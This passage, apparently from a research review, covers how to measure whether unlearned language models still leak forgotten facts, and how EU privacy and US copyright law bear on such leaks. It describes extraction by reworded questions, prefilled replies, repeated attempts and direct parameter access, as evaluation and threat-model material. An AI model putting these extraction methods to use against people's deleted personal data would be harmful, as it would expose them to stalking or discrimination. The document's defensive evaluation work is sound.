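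Singh and colleagues gave the models five paraphrases of each question to unlearn from and kept these separate from the paraphrases in the test. If the same paraphrases appear in both, a method can score well by suppressing just those wordings. Varied unlearning material does seem to help. Skow and colleagues treated translation as a kind of rewording and trained models on the same facts in six languages. After unlearning in English only, the models fully revealed 55% of the facts across the six languages. Unlearning in the best three languages cut this to 20%, and in all six to 14%, but the share of gibberish answers rose from 3% to 13% and then 17%.

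A questioner who doesn't stop at one attempt needs a different calculation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. At p = 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% in 10 attempts, 64% in 50 and 87% in 100.

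The independence assumption is doing a lot of work here. Take 100 facts with an average leakage of 2%. If every fact leaks in reply to 2% of attempts, then 50 attempts at each will recover about 64 of them. If two facts leak every time and the other 98 never do, 50 attempts at each will still recover only two. So an evaluator should estimate a separate probability pᵢ for each fact and average the results:

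share recovered within k attempts = (1 / N) · Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k].

Even this formula assumes that rewordings of one question are independent attempts. A model that resists one polite question tends to resist the next, so the formula overestimates the chance of a leak. But someone who learns from failed attempts and changes approach will do better than it predicts. If the model always picks its most probable next token, the same prompt always produces the same answer, so only a new wording counts as a new attempt.

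The questioner also has to recognise the right answer. Someone who asks 50 times for a date of birth and gets 30 different dates, one of them correct, hasn't learned much, but worst-case leakage would still count the fact as recovered. That is fair for facts that are easy to verify, such as a password. For a date of birth, it would be more sensible to test whether the correct answer stands out from the wrong ones, for instance by appearing most often.

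### Marking the answers

The evaluator must then decide which of thousands of answers reveal the fact. Searching for the exact answer is quick but misses many replies that reveal it. Yu and colleagues found the exact answer, or a known variant, in only 9.27% of replies from the model before unlearning. Even when the prompt asked outright for the stored answer, the figure was 17.75%. TOFU's answers are mostly full sentences, and a model can convey all of the content in different words. Cascade's 0.10% is therefore a reduction from about 9%, not from nearly 100%.

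Word overlap is more forgiving, but it can miss correct answers phrased differently and reward wrong ones. Suppose the reference answer is "Stephen King was born in 1947". The usual ROUGE score counts how many of its six words appear, in order, in the model's answer. "Stephen King was born in 1952" scores 5 out of 6 without leaking the birth year, while "1947" leaks it and scores only 1 out of 6. Singh and colleagues found that the score agreed poorly with human judgments on 360 queries.

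They replaced it with another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which used the question and the correct answer to judge whether each reply was correct. Its judgments agreed almost perfectly with human ones. Switching to this judge also changed the ranking of unlearning methods on RWKU, so some earlier rankings may reflect the scoring more than the methods.

Automatic judges still make mistakes. Skow and colleagues used the model Qwen3.5-27B to break each correct answer into separate facts and decide whether the reply disclosed each one fully, partly or not at all. A person then marked 192 of the facts, sampled to include many contested answers, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge and the person agreed on 81.8% of the facts. They agreed 94.7% of the time on whether an answer leaked completely, and the judge's rate of complete leakage was only 4 points below the person's. The judge's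 rate of any disclosure at all was 11 points below the person's.

So this judge is fairly reliable on complete leaks but misses many partial ones, and partial leaks are common. In one set of models that had unlearned in three of six languages, 29% of the answers leaked completely and 52% leaked at least partly. An evaluator has to choose which figure to count as the leakage rate, based on how much harm a partial answer can do. If partial leaks count, a person should mark a sample of the answers and use it to correct the judge's rate.

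An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can also measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which catches cases that reading its written answers would miss. Yu and colleagues trained a model to say that it didn't know the answers to the forget questions. Its replies had a word overlap of only 0.03 with the correct answers, but it still gave those answers an average probability of 0.79. Its extraction strength, the fraction of a correct answer that the model can complete when given the beginning, was 0.71.

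Yu and colleagues use this to show that teaching a model to refuse isn't enough, but some results for their own method, Cascade, follow the same pattern. On Gemma 3 4B, Cascade reduced word overlap to 0.01 but left extraction strength at 0.74, against 0.11 for the never-trained model. On Llama 3.2 3B, extraction strength was closer to that of the never-trained model, at 0.18 against 0.06. A person asking questions in a chat window may never get past such a refusal, but someone who can write the first words of the model's reply, or who has a copy of the model, may well do so. The choice between the two measures should therefore depend on the threat model.

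### Subtracting what any model would get

Some correct answers are luck. Singh and colleagues point out that many TOFU questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model that has forgotten everything still gets about half of them right. If the chance of guessing correctly is g and the model's accuracy is a, the usual correction is

(a − g) / (1 − g).

A model that gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right has a corrected score of 20%.

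Worst-case scoring makes this problem far worse. A model that guesses independently on each of 15 rewordings of a yes-or-no question will be right at least once 99.997% of the time, so it would score as leaking almost everything even if it knew nothing. For this reason, the history questions that Singh and colleagues wrote all ask for a specific date, name or place. An evaluator who has to use questions that are easier to guess should test the never-trained model on the same rewordings, score it by the same worst-case rule, and subtract its score from the unlearned model's.

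The comparison with the never-trained model also corrects for subtler advantages, such as knowing what a typical answer looks like. Skow and colleagues express it as residual access:

R = (p_U − p_N) / (p_B − p_N),

where p_U is the unlearned model's score, p_N the never-trained model's, and p_B the score of the model before unlearning. R is 0 if the unlearned model matches the never-trained one and 1 if unlearning achieved nothing. A negative value means that the model does worse than one that never saw the material.

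Skow and colleagues apply the formula to probabilities, but it works for any score. The table shows its results for the average scores that Yu and colleagues measured across their five kinds of query. Before unlearning, the model gave the exact answer 9.27% of the time and had a word overlap of 0.445. The never-trained model scored 0.32% and 0.304.

| Method | Exact answers | Word overlap | R from exact answers | R from word overlap |
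|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 5.38% | 0.414 | 57% | 78% |
| RMU | 0.62% | 0.288 | 3% | −11% |
| PDU | 0.35% | 0.230 | 0% | −52% |
| NPO | 0.00% | 0.268 | −4% | −26% |
| Cascade | 0.10% | 0.043 | −2% | −185% |

NPO's overlap of 0.268 is no evidence of leakage, because the never-trained model scores higher. Yu and colleagues read it as a sign of partial recovery that the exact-answer measure misses, but it probably comes from words that any sensible answer to the question would share with the correct one. Cascade's overlap of 0.043 is the best in the table under the zero-output reference, but the furthest from the target under the never-trained reference. Its answers have become unlike those of a model that simply doesn't know, as one would expect if it often refuses or gives very short replies. Only SimNPO clearly leaks by both the exact-answer and overlap measures.

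Averages of R hide the worst case, just as averages of raw leakage do. Skow and colleagues trained models on facts in one language, made them unlearn those facts in the same language, and then asked about the facts in up to 173 other languages. The table gives 1 − R as a percentage, the share of the gap that each method closed. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a term to protect the retain set, like the recipe in the first section.

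| Method | Question and answer in the original language | Question in another language, answer in the original | Question and answer in another language | Access left in the worst other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

RMU matched the never-trained model almost exactly in the language used for unlearning, but in the worst other language about three quarters of the original access remained. GradDiff averaged 110.5% in other languages, meaning it pushed the correct answers below the never-trained level overall, but in its worst language a quarter of the access remained. An evaluator who saw only the average would think GradDiff had overshot in every language.

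R becomes unstable when the model had little access to begin with, because the denominator is then close to zero. Skow and colleagues therefore left out any language in which the model's score before unlearning was below 0.10, or less than 0.05 above the never-trained score. An evaluator could similarly drop rewordings that even the original model could hardly answer. Reporting how many were dropped would be sensible, since a large number suggests that the rewordings are poor.

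### Verbatim recall, factual recall and traces of membership

Researchers did not always separate different kinds of leakage, and the 2024 MUSE benchmark did much to change that. Three of its six criteria concern what the model should lose. They test verbatim recall, factual recall and whether anyone can tell that a passage was in the training data. The last test uses a membership inference attack, which typically checks whether the model assigns the passage a higher probability than comparable text outside its training data. MUSE compares how well the attack works on the unlearned model with how well it works on a model never trained on the material, and a score of 0 means no difference.

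These measures can disagree sharply, as Choi and colleagues found when they ran SAUL on MUSE's Harry Potter task.

| Model | Verbatim recall | Factual recall | Membership traces | Factual recall on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Never-trained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| After SAUL | 0.0 | 0.8 | −16.7 | 48.3 |

The never-trained model still gets 28.9 on factual recall, presumably because the fan wiki in the retain set covers many of the same events. SAUL pushes the model's score far below that and also damages its recall of the wiki. Yet the membership attack still separates the SAUL model from the never-trained one, with more than a quarter of the original gap remaining. Another method in the same comparison, designed to resist later relearning, almost eliminated the traces, with a score of −2.1, but the model's recall on the retain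 set fell to 39.

No benchmark has fully replaced MUSE; Yu and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both still reported scores on it in 2026. The position paper on weak benchmarks showed how fragile the scores of that period were. Singh and colleagues report that on TOFU and an earlier Harry Potter benchmark, rewording a question or altering one option in a multiple-choice item was enough to bring back correct answers. Researchers have filled MUSE's gaps separately. The worst-case test from Singh and colleagues covers changes in wording, judges assess answers that ROUGE scores wrongly, and Skow and colleagues extend the comparison with a model never trained on the material to other languages.

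No test yet combines these additions. Yu and colleagues and Choi and colleagues used reworded questions on models that had unlearned TOFU's invented authors, but used MUSE's own questions for the news articles and novels. Singh and colleagues took the worst case over many rewordings, but they had no model that had never been trained on the facts to compare with, because the facts came from the models' original training, which was too expensive to repeat. The missing comparison may not matter much for the history facts, which are obscure, but it would for a famous novel, because a model can learn the plot from reviews, film summaries and fan sites without seeing the book.

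## Judging leakage after a request to delete personal data

Someone who asks a developer to delete her home address wants to stop strangers from finding her house. Suppose Marta Kell lives at 14 Weir Lane in Ostermere. A man looking for her could prompt a model with "Where does Marta Kell live?", "What address should I put on Marta Kell's parcel?" or "Marta Kell's house is on ...", and the address would lead him to her whichever prompt produced it. So would an answer that she lives in the second house past the weir. The leak is therefore a failure even if it took a reworded question or the answer didn't repeat the source's wording.

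Rewording also fails to hide a diagnosis. An employer who hears that an applicant takes medication for her seizures learns as much as one who reads "epilepsy" in her file. Even hiding the name may not help, because a combination of details can identify someone. The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, give the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs. If only one person does both, the combination identifies him. Likewise, a filter that blocks Marta Kell's name achieves little if the model will still reveal where Ostermere's only vet lives.

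Judging a model by what people can get out of it could be called the output reading. There is also a consent reading. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, to use personal data. If the developer trained on Marta's medical record without one, the wrong happened before anybody asked the model a question. She is owed removal of the data's influence, and suppressing the answers doesn't provide it. But if a model retrained without her record correctly infers her illness from lawful sources, the developer may have done everything she could ask, as Cooper and colleagues argued in 2024. EU law contains support for both readings.

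### What the right to erasure covers

Article 17 of the GDPR lets a person require a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to erase data about her without undue delay. She needs one of six grounds:

- the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
- she withdraws her consent and the controller has no other legal basis;
- she objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue;
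- the controller used the data unlawfully;
- another law requires erasure;
- the controller collected the data through an online service offered to a child.

The controller can refuse to erase personal data to the extent that it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, or legal claims. It can also refuse if erasure would make archiving, research or statistical work impossible or seriously impair it.

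An evaluator should therefore check whether a deletion request was valid before treating a leak as a breach. Ilse Brandt, the former mayor, would probably struggle to make a newspaper erase the report of her resignation. It is less clear whether an AI developer could rely on the same exception. Neither the newspaper nor the developer would have much of an argument for keeping Marta Kell's address.

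The GDPR doesn't define "erase". A pending case at the EU Court of Justice concerns a former Catholic who wanted the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its baptismal register. The diocese struck out his entry but left it legible. On 1 October 2026 Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the court, gave a non-binding opinion, which the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin summarises in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). In her view, if the national court finds that the man has a right to erasure, the diocese has to make whatever identifies him illegible. It could still record when and where the baptism took place, if this doesn't identify him. A model that refuses the obvious question but answers a reworded one is much like the struck-out entry, because people can still get the information from it.

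A developer usually has to deal with both the record in its training dataset and whatever the model learned from it. Deleting the record is easy. The EDPB's *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (2025) explains that removing what the model learned is harder because each training update depends on all the earlier ones, so one person's data affects every later update.

Some practitioners conclude that an erasure request need not lead to retraining. *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, proposes dropping the record from every future training run instead. The article acknowledges that regulators have not yet tested this position in enforcement. Under this approach, the current model stays in use until the next one replaces it, and until then only suppression protects the person. The Leiden Law Blog's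 *Erasing personal data in an AI era* doubts that approximate unlearning would meet the standard of "complete and permanent erasure" in some privacy laws, and describes output filtering as imperfect for a similar reason.

### The EDPB's test for a trained model

Article 17 applies only to personal data, so if a model contains none, there is nothing in it to erase. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model as containing no personal data only if, for every person whose data trained it, there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody extracts the person's data directly from the model and an insignificant likelihood that somebody obtains it through queries, intentionally or not. Assessing both likelihoods means considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

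The part about queries covers all paraphrase leakage, including leaks to users who weren't looking for the information. The EDPB also uses "regurgitation" more broadly than most researchers do, to mean any output that directly relates to the training data. Under that definition, a model could regurgitate Marta's address without repeating any phrase from the source document.

The part about extraction covers more than rewording can test. The EDPB accepts that controls on a model's outputs may make queries less likely to reveal personal data, but notes that they may not stop someone with direct access to the model. A model that has learned to refuse, like the one Yu and colleagues tested, can still give a high probability to the answers it was meant to forget. That might be tolerable in a chatbot on a company's own servers, but it would be alarming in a model whose parameters anyone can download.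 Under the opinion, authorities may expect less resistance to attack from a model that only employees can use.

The standard protects every person, so leakage should be judged for each person rather than averaged. Suppose 1,000 people have asked for deletion, and the model gives one man's address every time somebody asks for it but never reveals anyone else's. The model fails the standard even though the average leakage is 0.1%. The draft anonymisation guidelines apply the same rule. They count a technique for identifying people as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset.

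The opinion also puts the burden of proof on the developer. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the developer's measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks the test included, so a developer that tried one wording per person has evidence only about that wording.

Under the draft guidelines, the likelihood of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in reality. A means of identification doesn't count if it is impossible, if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or if the law forbids it and people actually obey. A contract isn't a legal prohibition in this sense, so a developer that bans searches for private addresses in its terms of use still needs technical protection. Rewording a question takes a few seconds and no skill,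 and none of these exclusions seems to apply to it.

The EDPB also requires a leak to be close and reliable enough for somebody to single a person out and treat her differently, though it needn't be perfectly accurate. "Weir Lane" without the house number would meet that standard in a village. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of all the employees in a big organisation and gets only one right with significant confidence, but can't tell which one. The EDPB doesn't count this as a successful inference. The same reasoning would excuse a model that gives Marta's address among many wrong ones, unless the person asking can check them.

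These documents fit erasure requests imperfectly. The draft guidelines expressly give no guidance on laws that require a controller to erase the original data, and both documents' tests cover everyone in the dataset. A model could retain nothing about Marta and still fail because of someone else's data. Applying the EDPB's two conditions to Marta alone is a sensible way to judge her request, but this changes the EDPB's test.

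### What the EDPB concedes about deletion

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, covers companies that collect training data from the internet. These companies usually rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis, which requires them to weigh their interest against the rights of the people whose data they collect. Measures that limit memorisation and regurgitation count in the company's favour.

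The EDPB admits in the same draft that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model, as PPC Land reports in *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026). For sensitive data that a company may collect unintentionally, such as health records, the draft therefore sets duties at several stages. The company should filter out such data before collection and delete any that gets past the filters, including when someone asks. During development it should test whether anyone can extract the data and add output filters. After release it should monitor the model's output and strengthen the filters if sensitive data appears. The EDPB mentions unlearning as a possible future alternative to retraining.

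*Regulating the Irreversible* (National Law Review, 2026) criticises counting filters in the company's favour. A filter leaves the data in the model's parameters and only stops it from appearing in outputs, so it does not reduce the interference with the person's rights, and counting it would reward effort instead of results. This objection is strong under the consent reading but weaker under the output reading, because a filter that stops every wording prevents most of the harm Marta fears. Few filters are likely to be that good. A filter looking for the string "14 Weir Lane", for example, would miss "the second house past the weir".

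Neither draft seems to have become final since the consultation closed on 30 October 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin still called the anonymisation guidelines a draft on 10 November in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), and in mid-November the EDPB's consultation page for the scraping guidelines offered only version 1.0. The anonymisation document itself states that the board adopted it for public consultation, although PPC Land reported in July that the EDPB had finalised it. The EDPB did complete its guidelines on legitimate interests on 10 November, according to Foley & Lardner's *No More Default Setting* (2026). Governments are also negotiating changes to the GDPR, though the position the Council of the EU agreed in October keeps the definition of personal data.

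### Facts the model could have worked out for itself

The consent reading needs a way to handle inferences, and the draft anonymisation guidelines contain a fairly precise one. An inference counts against the data only if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect her rights and interests, relies on that data, and couldn't come from general knowledge or facts about the population. For example, someone might infer from "green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but this wouldn't count because the data behind the inference isn't about Connor.

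The EDPB suggests three ways to establish this. The assessor can trace how somebody drew the inference. If that is impossible, the assessor can compare results produced with and without the person's records. If the original data no longer exists, the assessor can show that general knowledge would have led to the same conclusion.

Applied to a language model, the comparison uses the never-trained model. Let U be the unlearned model, N the model trained without any data relating to the person, S the fact about her and c whatever the person asking already knows. The quantity of interest is

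Pr[U gives S, given c] − Pr[N gives S, given c].

Suppose someone gives the unlearned model Marta's age, her rash, her joint pain and the name of her drug, and asks what illness she has. If it answers "lupus" 61% of the time and a model never trained on her record does so 60% of the time, almost all of the answer comes from medical knowledge. Now suppose the question includes only her name and town. If the never-trained model answers "lupus" 1% of the time and the unlearned model 35%, her record is still affecting the unlearned model. An evaluator should therefore ask both models the same reworded questions, with and without personal details.

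The model passed in Ilse Brandt's case because fifty newspaper articles about her resignation stayed in the training data. The EDPB's comparison removes all of the person's data, including those articles. A model never trained on her data could give the year only by luck, so the unlearned model evidently holds her personal data. The developer may still not have to erase it, because it may have a legal basis for using newspaper reports or be able to rely on an exception. A developer whose model learned a patient's illness from fifty copies of a stolen hospital file would have a much harder time finding either.

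"Lawful sources" therefore covers two situations. If a model infers Marta's illness from data about other patients, the inference doesn't show that it still holds her data. If it learned about the illness from a magazine interview she gave, it does hold her data, and the developer has to justify keeping it.

A model can hurt Marta Kell by inferring her illness, even without the data she asked to have deleted. The statement "Marta Kell has lupus" is personal data about her health as soon as the model produces it, whatever its source, and the GDPR prohibits most uses of health data. Deleting her data could therefore satisfy her request and still leave the model unfit to answer employers' questions about her.

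A leaked home address is easier to judge than a leaked diagnosis because a model can't infer a house number from general knowledge. If a model repeatedly gives 14 Weir Lane as Marta's address, it learned the address from data about her, and something went wrong under both the consent and output readings. The evaluator should switch off web search first, because otherwise the chatbot may have found the address on a website.

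### Whether a model holds personal data at all

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper arguing that a language model doesn't store personal data, which would make much of the work of judging leakage unnecessary. According to the paper, training breaks text into tokens, and the model keeps only statistical relationships between these fragments, none of which refers to a particular person. The paper also argued that an output matching the training data may be a coincidence.

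The authority concluded that rights of access, correction and erasure apply to the inputs and outputs of a chatbot or other system, but can't apply to the model inside it. Training on personal data still needs a legal basis, but a breach at that stage doesn't by itself make later use of the model unlawful. For Marta, only the output reading would then matter after training. She could demand that a chatbot stop giving her address, but not that the developer remove it from the parameters.

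The EDPB took a different view five months later, in its 2024 opinion. It wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Models trained on personal data are therefore not always anonymous, and authorities have to judge each case. The EDPB agrees with Hamburg that unlawful training should not affect the later use of a model that has since been made anonymous. But it requires the developer to demonstrate the anonymity, which Hamburg takes for granted.

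The technical evidence mostly favours the EDPB. Llama 3.1 70B also consists of statistical relationships between fragments, yet Cooper, Lemley and colleagues extracted a nearly complete Harry Potter novel from it, so it seems strange to deny that the model held the book in a meaningful sense. Coincidence could explain a model correctly giving someone's birth year or common illness, but hardly a full address that it repeats under ten different wordings. Hamburg's view is more plausible for the many people whose details appeared once in a huge dataset and no longer come out under any known attack. The EDPB also accepts that a model may hold nothing recoverable about anyone.

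In practice, Hamburg and the EDPB disagree about fewer cases than it first seems. If a reworded prompt brings out Marta's address, Hamburg would want the operator to fix the outputs, and the EDPB would treat the model itself as personal data. They differ when a filter works well but the parameters still hold the address. Hamburg would then consider the filter enough, while the EDPB would do so only if nobody is reasonably likely to get around it or get hold of the model.

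### How far the search-engine rulings carry over

EU courts have more experience with search engines than with language models. In 2014 the Court of Justice gave people a right to have certain results removed from searches for their names. The French data protection authority, CNIL, then ordered Google to remove such results from every version of its site. Google removed them only from its European versions, and CNIL fined it €100,000.

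In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the court held that EU law didn't require Google to remove search results worldwide. Google had to remove them from the versions of its search engine for all EU member states and, where necessary, take measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU who search for the person's name from reaching the links through other versions.

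The phrase is attractive as a standard for unlearning because a model could meet it even if some people still got the data. But it concerned people who might get around the removal by switching to another country's version of the site, and how much an obstacle discourages people depends on the effort needed to get past it. If a model refuses "Where does Marta Kell live?" but answers "What's Marta Kell's postal address?", the obstacle would hardly discourage anyone. There is a stronger case that a model meets the standard if it reveals the address only after several hundred carefully chosen prompts.

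Other parts of the ruling apply poorly to language models. It covers only searches for a person's name, so the newspaper article stays online and a search for "Ostermere mayor resignation" can still find it. That limit doesn't justify letting a model refuse only questions that include the person's name. A model that answers "Who lives at 14 Weir Lane?" gives out the information itself, whereas a search engine points to pages that somebody else published, and that publisher may have its own right to keep them up.

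A second ruling from the same day, *GC and Others*, gave search engines some flexibility over sensitive data, holding them to the rules within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB wants to extend this by analogy to sensitive data that AI developers scrape by accident. *Regulating the Irreversible* replies persuasively that the court could be flexible because a search engine can remove a result for one person, on request, and anybody can check that it has gone. Developers can't yet do this with a model. A model's leakage under rewording should therefore probably face closer scrutiny than a search engine's, since testing has to replace the simple check that a link has gone.

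### Who asks, and how many times

The draft anonymisation guidelines list people who might try to identify someone: partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours, rogue employees, journalists, police and intelligence agencies, unethical companies and criminals. Which of these people matter depends on who can access the data. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, because motives are hard to prove and change over time. A developer therefore can't dismiss Marta's request by arguing that nobody cares where she lives.

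Three kinds of people might plausibly ask a public chatbot about her. A curious acquaintance types a few ordinary questions and believes the first confident answer. A stalker knows her family and habits, tries many wordings and can check an address by walking past the house. A data broker wants details on as many people as possible, so it automates its questions but asks only a few about each person. Sidley, another law firm, explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that under the draft guidelines an assessor takes into account a sophisticated broker's broader means and a weaker party's limits.

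The table shows how these differences affect a small leak. It assumes that each attempt has a 0.2% chance of producing the right address and that attempts are independent. These assumptions exaggerate the effect of repetition for people whose address the model never reveals. The numbers of attempts are guesses.

| Person asking | Attempts per target | Targets | Chance of at least one correct answer per target |
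|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance | 5 | 1 | 1% |
| Stalker | 500 | 1 | 63% |
| Data broker | 20 | 1,000,000 | 4% |

The broker's answers would include the right address for about 39,000 people. But that address would appear once among twenty replies, and the broker would often have no way to pick it out, much like the salaries in the EDPB's example. A broker with an old customer database to compare the replies with can do much better. The most useful measure for a broker is therefore how often the model's most frequent answer is correct. For a stalker, any correct answer should count. For an acquaintance, average leakage over ordinary wordings is close to the real risk.

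The stalker is the hardest test for a chatbot, and persistence is getting easier for him. The EDPB expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of identifying people, and recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment. If an agent can write and send 500 rewordings in a few minutes, a budget of five questions for an ordinary person starts to look too small. An employee with a copy of the model is a different problem, because he can read its probabilities directly and doesn't need to find the right wording.

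### What reworded questions recover about real people

Experiments on invented authors can't show how well unlearning hides facts about real people, which a model may have learned from many documents. The 2025 ORT experiment by Ye and colleagues comes closer, because its questions are about 200 real, famous people. Its results look worse when expressed as the probability the model still gives to the correct answer. After rejection tuning, that probability averaged about 19% for Llama 3 8B on a plain question and 51% on a fill-in-the-blank sentence. Even concept redirection, the best of the five methods, left about 13% and 31%.

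A developer that tested only plain questions would therefore have underestimated the risk by more than half. Even the lower figures are far above the 0.2% in the table. At 13% per attempt, an acquaintance who asked five independent questions would have about a 50% chance of getting the right answer at least once.

These figures probably overstate the leakage for someone like Marta. A famous writer's birth year appears in thousands of documents, while Marta's address may appear in two or three, and O'Neill and colleagues found that models use a fact less reliably when the training text repeats only one phrasing of it. A leaked birth year also does little harm to a famous writer, who would be unlikely to get it erased anyway. The experiment shows how hard it can be to remove a fact about a person from a model, but it doesn't measure how often models hold the kind of fact that private people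 want to hide.

When a private person asks for their address to be deleted, the evaluator has to know the address to recognise it in the model's answers. A hash of "14 Weir Lane" kept for later checks would match only that exact wording and miss "the second house past the weir". A developer that wants to check reworded outputs should run the test before it deletes its record of the address, and keep only the scores.

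## Judging leakage after a copyright complaint

Leaking a home address does the same harm however the model words it, but copyright protects only an author's expression, not the facts or ideas expressed. Suppose a model has unlearned a novel with a line about harbour lamps going out. If it still repeats the line word for word when asked an unexpected question, the unlearning has failed. If a reader asks what happens in the harbour at night and the model replies that the lamps go out, it has revealed nothing that the novelist's copyright covers.

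After a copyright complaint, a model that copies the protected work fails even if the query was reworded, but a model that rewords the work in its answer usually passes. Privacy tests count any answer that conveys the fact as a leak, so an evaluator who uses their marking rules here will fail models for knowing a plot. Searching only for the author's exact words will pass models that copy her in other ways.

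### How far an answer can stray from the text and still infringe

In the United States, copying a substantial amount of an author's original expression is infringement unless it qualifies as fair use, which allows some limited copying without permission. *COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) traces the rule that copying need not be word for word to *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). The court warned that without this rule "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". It also observed that a play can be described more and more generally, by leaving out more of its incidents, until only an idea remains. The studio won because its film shared little with the play beyond a feud between a Jewish and an Irish family whose children marry.

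The table applies that scale to an invented novel in which Ada, a harbour clerk, discovers that her father uses the lamps to signal to smugglers. The verdicts are rough, and a court could disagree with any of those in the middle rows.

| What the model writes | Likely view under US law |
|---|---|
| A page of the novel with a few words changed | Copying, because small changes don't help |
| The same page retold sentence by sentence with synonyms | Probably copying, because the images, dialogue and order survive |
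| A "new" story in which Ada finds the same signals, burns the same ledger and escapes on the same boat | Possibly copying, because it takes the plot and characters |
| A scene-by-scene summary that somebody could read instead of the novel | Disputed |
| "A clerk finds out that her father helps smugglers" | Very unlikely to be copying |
| "She burns the ledger", in reply to a question about chapter twelve | Very unlikely to be copying |

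In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York refused to dismiss a claim by a group of authors that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their books. He concluded that a jury could find ChatGPT's detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel because it reproduced the plot, characters and themes. In November, Judge Colleen McMahon, also in New York, refused to dismiss news publishers' claims against Cohere, a Canadian AI company, over what the publishers call "substitutive summaries" of their articles. Cohere argued that the summaries only restated facts, but she found it plausible that they also took the articles' expression.

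Neither judge decided that a summary infringes. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they could support a case, and Stein left fair use for later. But an evaluator can no longer assume that an answer is safe because it shares no long phrase with the source. Neither ruling settles how to treat a leak that needs an unusual prompt, because asking for a summary is an ordinary request.

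The law also allows more copying from a mainly factual work than from fiction, as Chen and colleagues note. A model that reports, in its own order and words, that a mayor resigned in 2014 has copied almost nothing from the newspaper that broke the story. Retelling a novel is much harder to defend, because the novelist invented the events as well as the sentences.

The never-trained model is an awkward reference here. An author can't normally complain about text that somebody else wrote independently, so it seems fair to excuse whatever a model would produce without her book. But a model can learn her sentences from other places. Cooper and colleagues found in a 2025 study of 200 books that the seven largest models they tested had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. Phi 4, whose developer did not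 train it on whole copyrighted books, still reproduced passages that a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates quotes from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

A model trained without *Beloved* would probably still recite the passages that other websites quote, so a test that uses such a model as its reference would not count reciting them as failure. That seems harmless for a famous line. If the other websites host pirate copies of the whole novel, it is not harmless, and the developer has made the forget set too narrow, as with the fifty copies of the stolen hospital file.

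### Measuring copied words and copied stories

Researchers have mostly measured word-for-word copying, because a computer can count matching words. COPYBENCH was an early attempt to measure copied stories as well.

Chen and colleagues tested for literal copying with 758 passages from 16 novels. They gave a model the first 200 words of each passage and compared its continuation with the next 50. A continuation counted as a copy if its word overlap with the book (the ROUGE score from the measurement section) exceeded 0.8. They tested for non-literal copying with 118 novels that have published study guides. GPT-4 picked out about twenty key events from each guide's summary. The researchers then gave a model the opening of one event, asked it to write an original story, and had a smaller language model count the book's events in the story. A story counted as copying events if it passed a threshold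 of five, and as copying characters if it passed a threshold of three names that weren't in the prompt.

The researchers also asked the models questions about the books, because they wanted the models to keep what they knew about them. The table gives the percentage of prompts that led to copying and a score out of 100 for factual answers.

| Model | Literal copying | Copied events | Copied characters | Factual answers |
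|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 18.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, told not to copy | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% | 39.9 |
| Llama 3 70B with MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 36.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 41.9 |

MemFree checks each new token as the model writes and rejects any that would complete a run of words from the protected text. It cut literal copying by 94% but barely changed the copying of events and characters, so an evaluator who measured only word overlap would have wrongly thought the problem nearly solved. MemFree also left the model's factual answers unchanged, which suits copyright law because facts are free to use.

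The instruction-tuned version of the model, which Meta had trained further to behave as an assistant, copied much less of everything but scored about a quarter lower on factual answers. Nobody outside Meta can say which part of that training caused the change, because the company hasn't published the data. Telling the original model not to copy existing works barely reduced copying.

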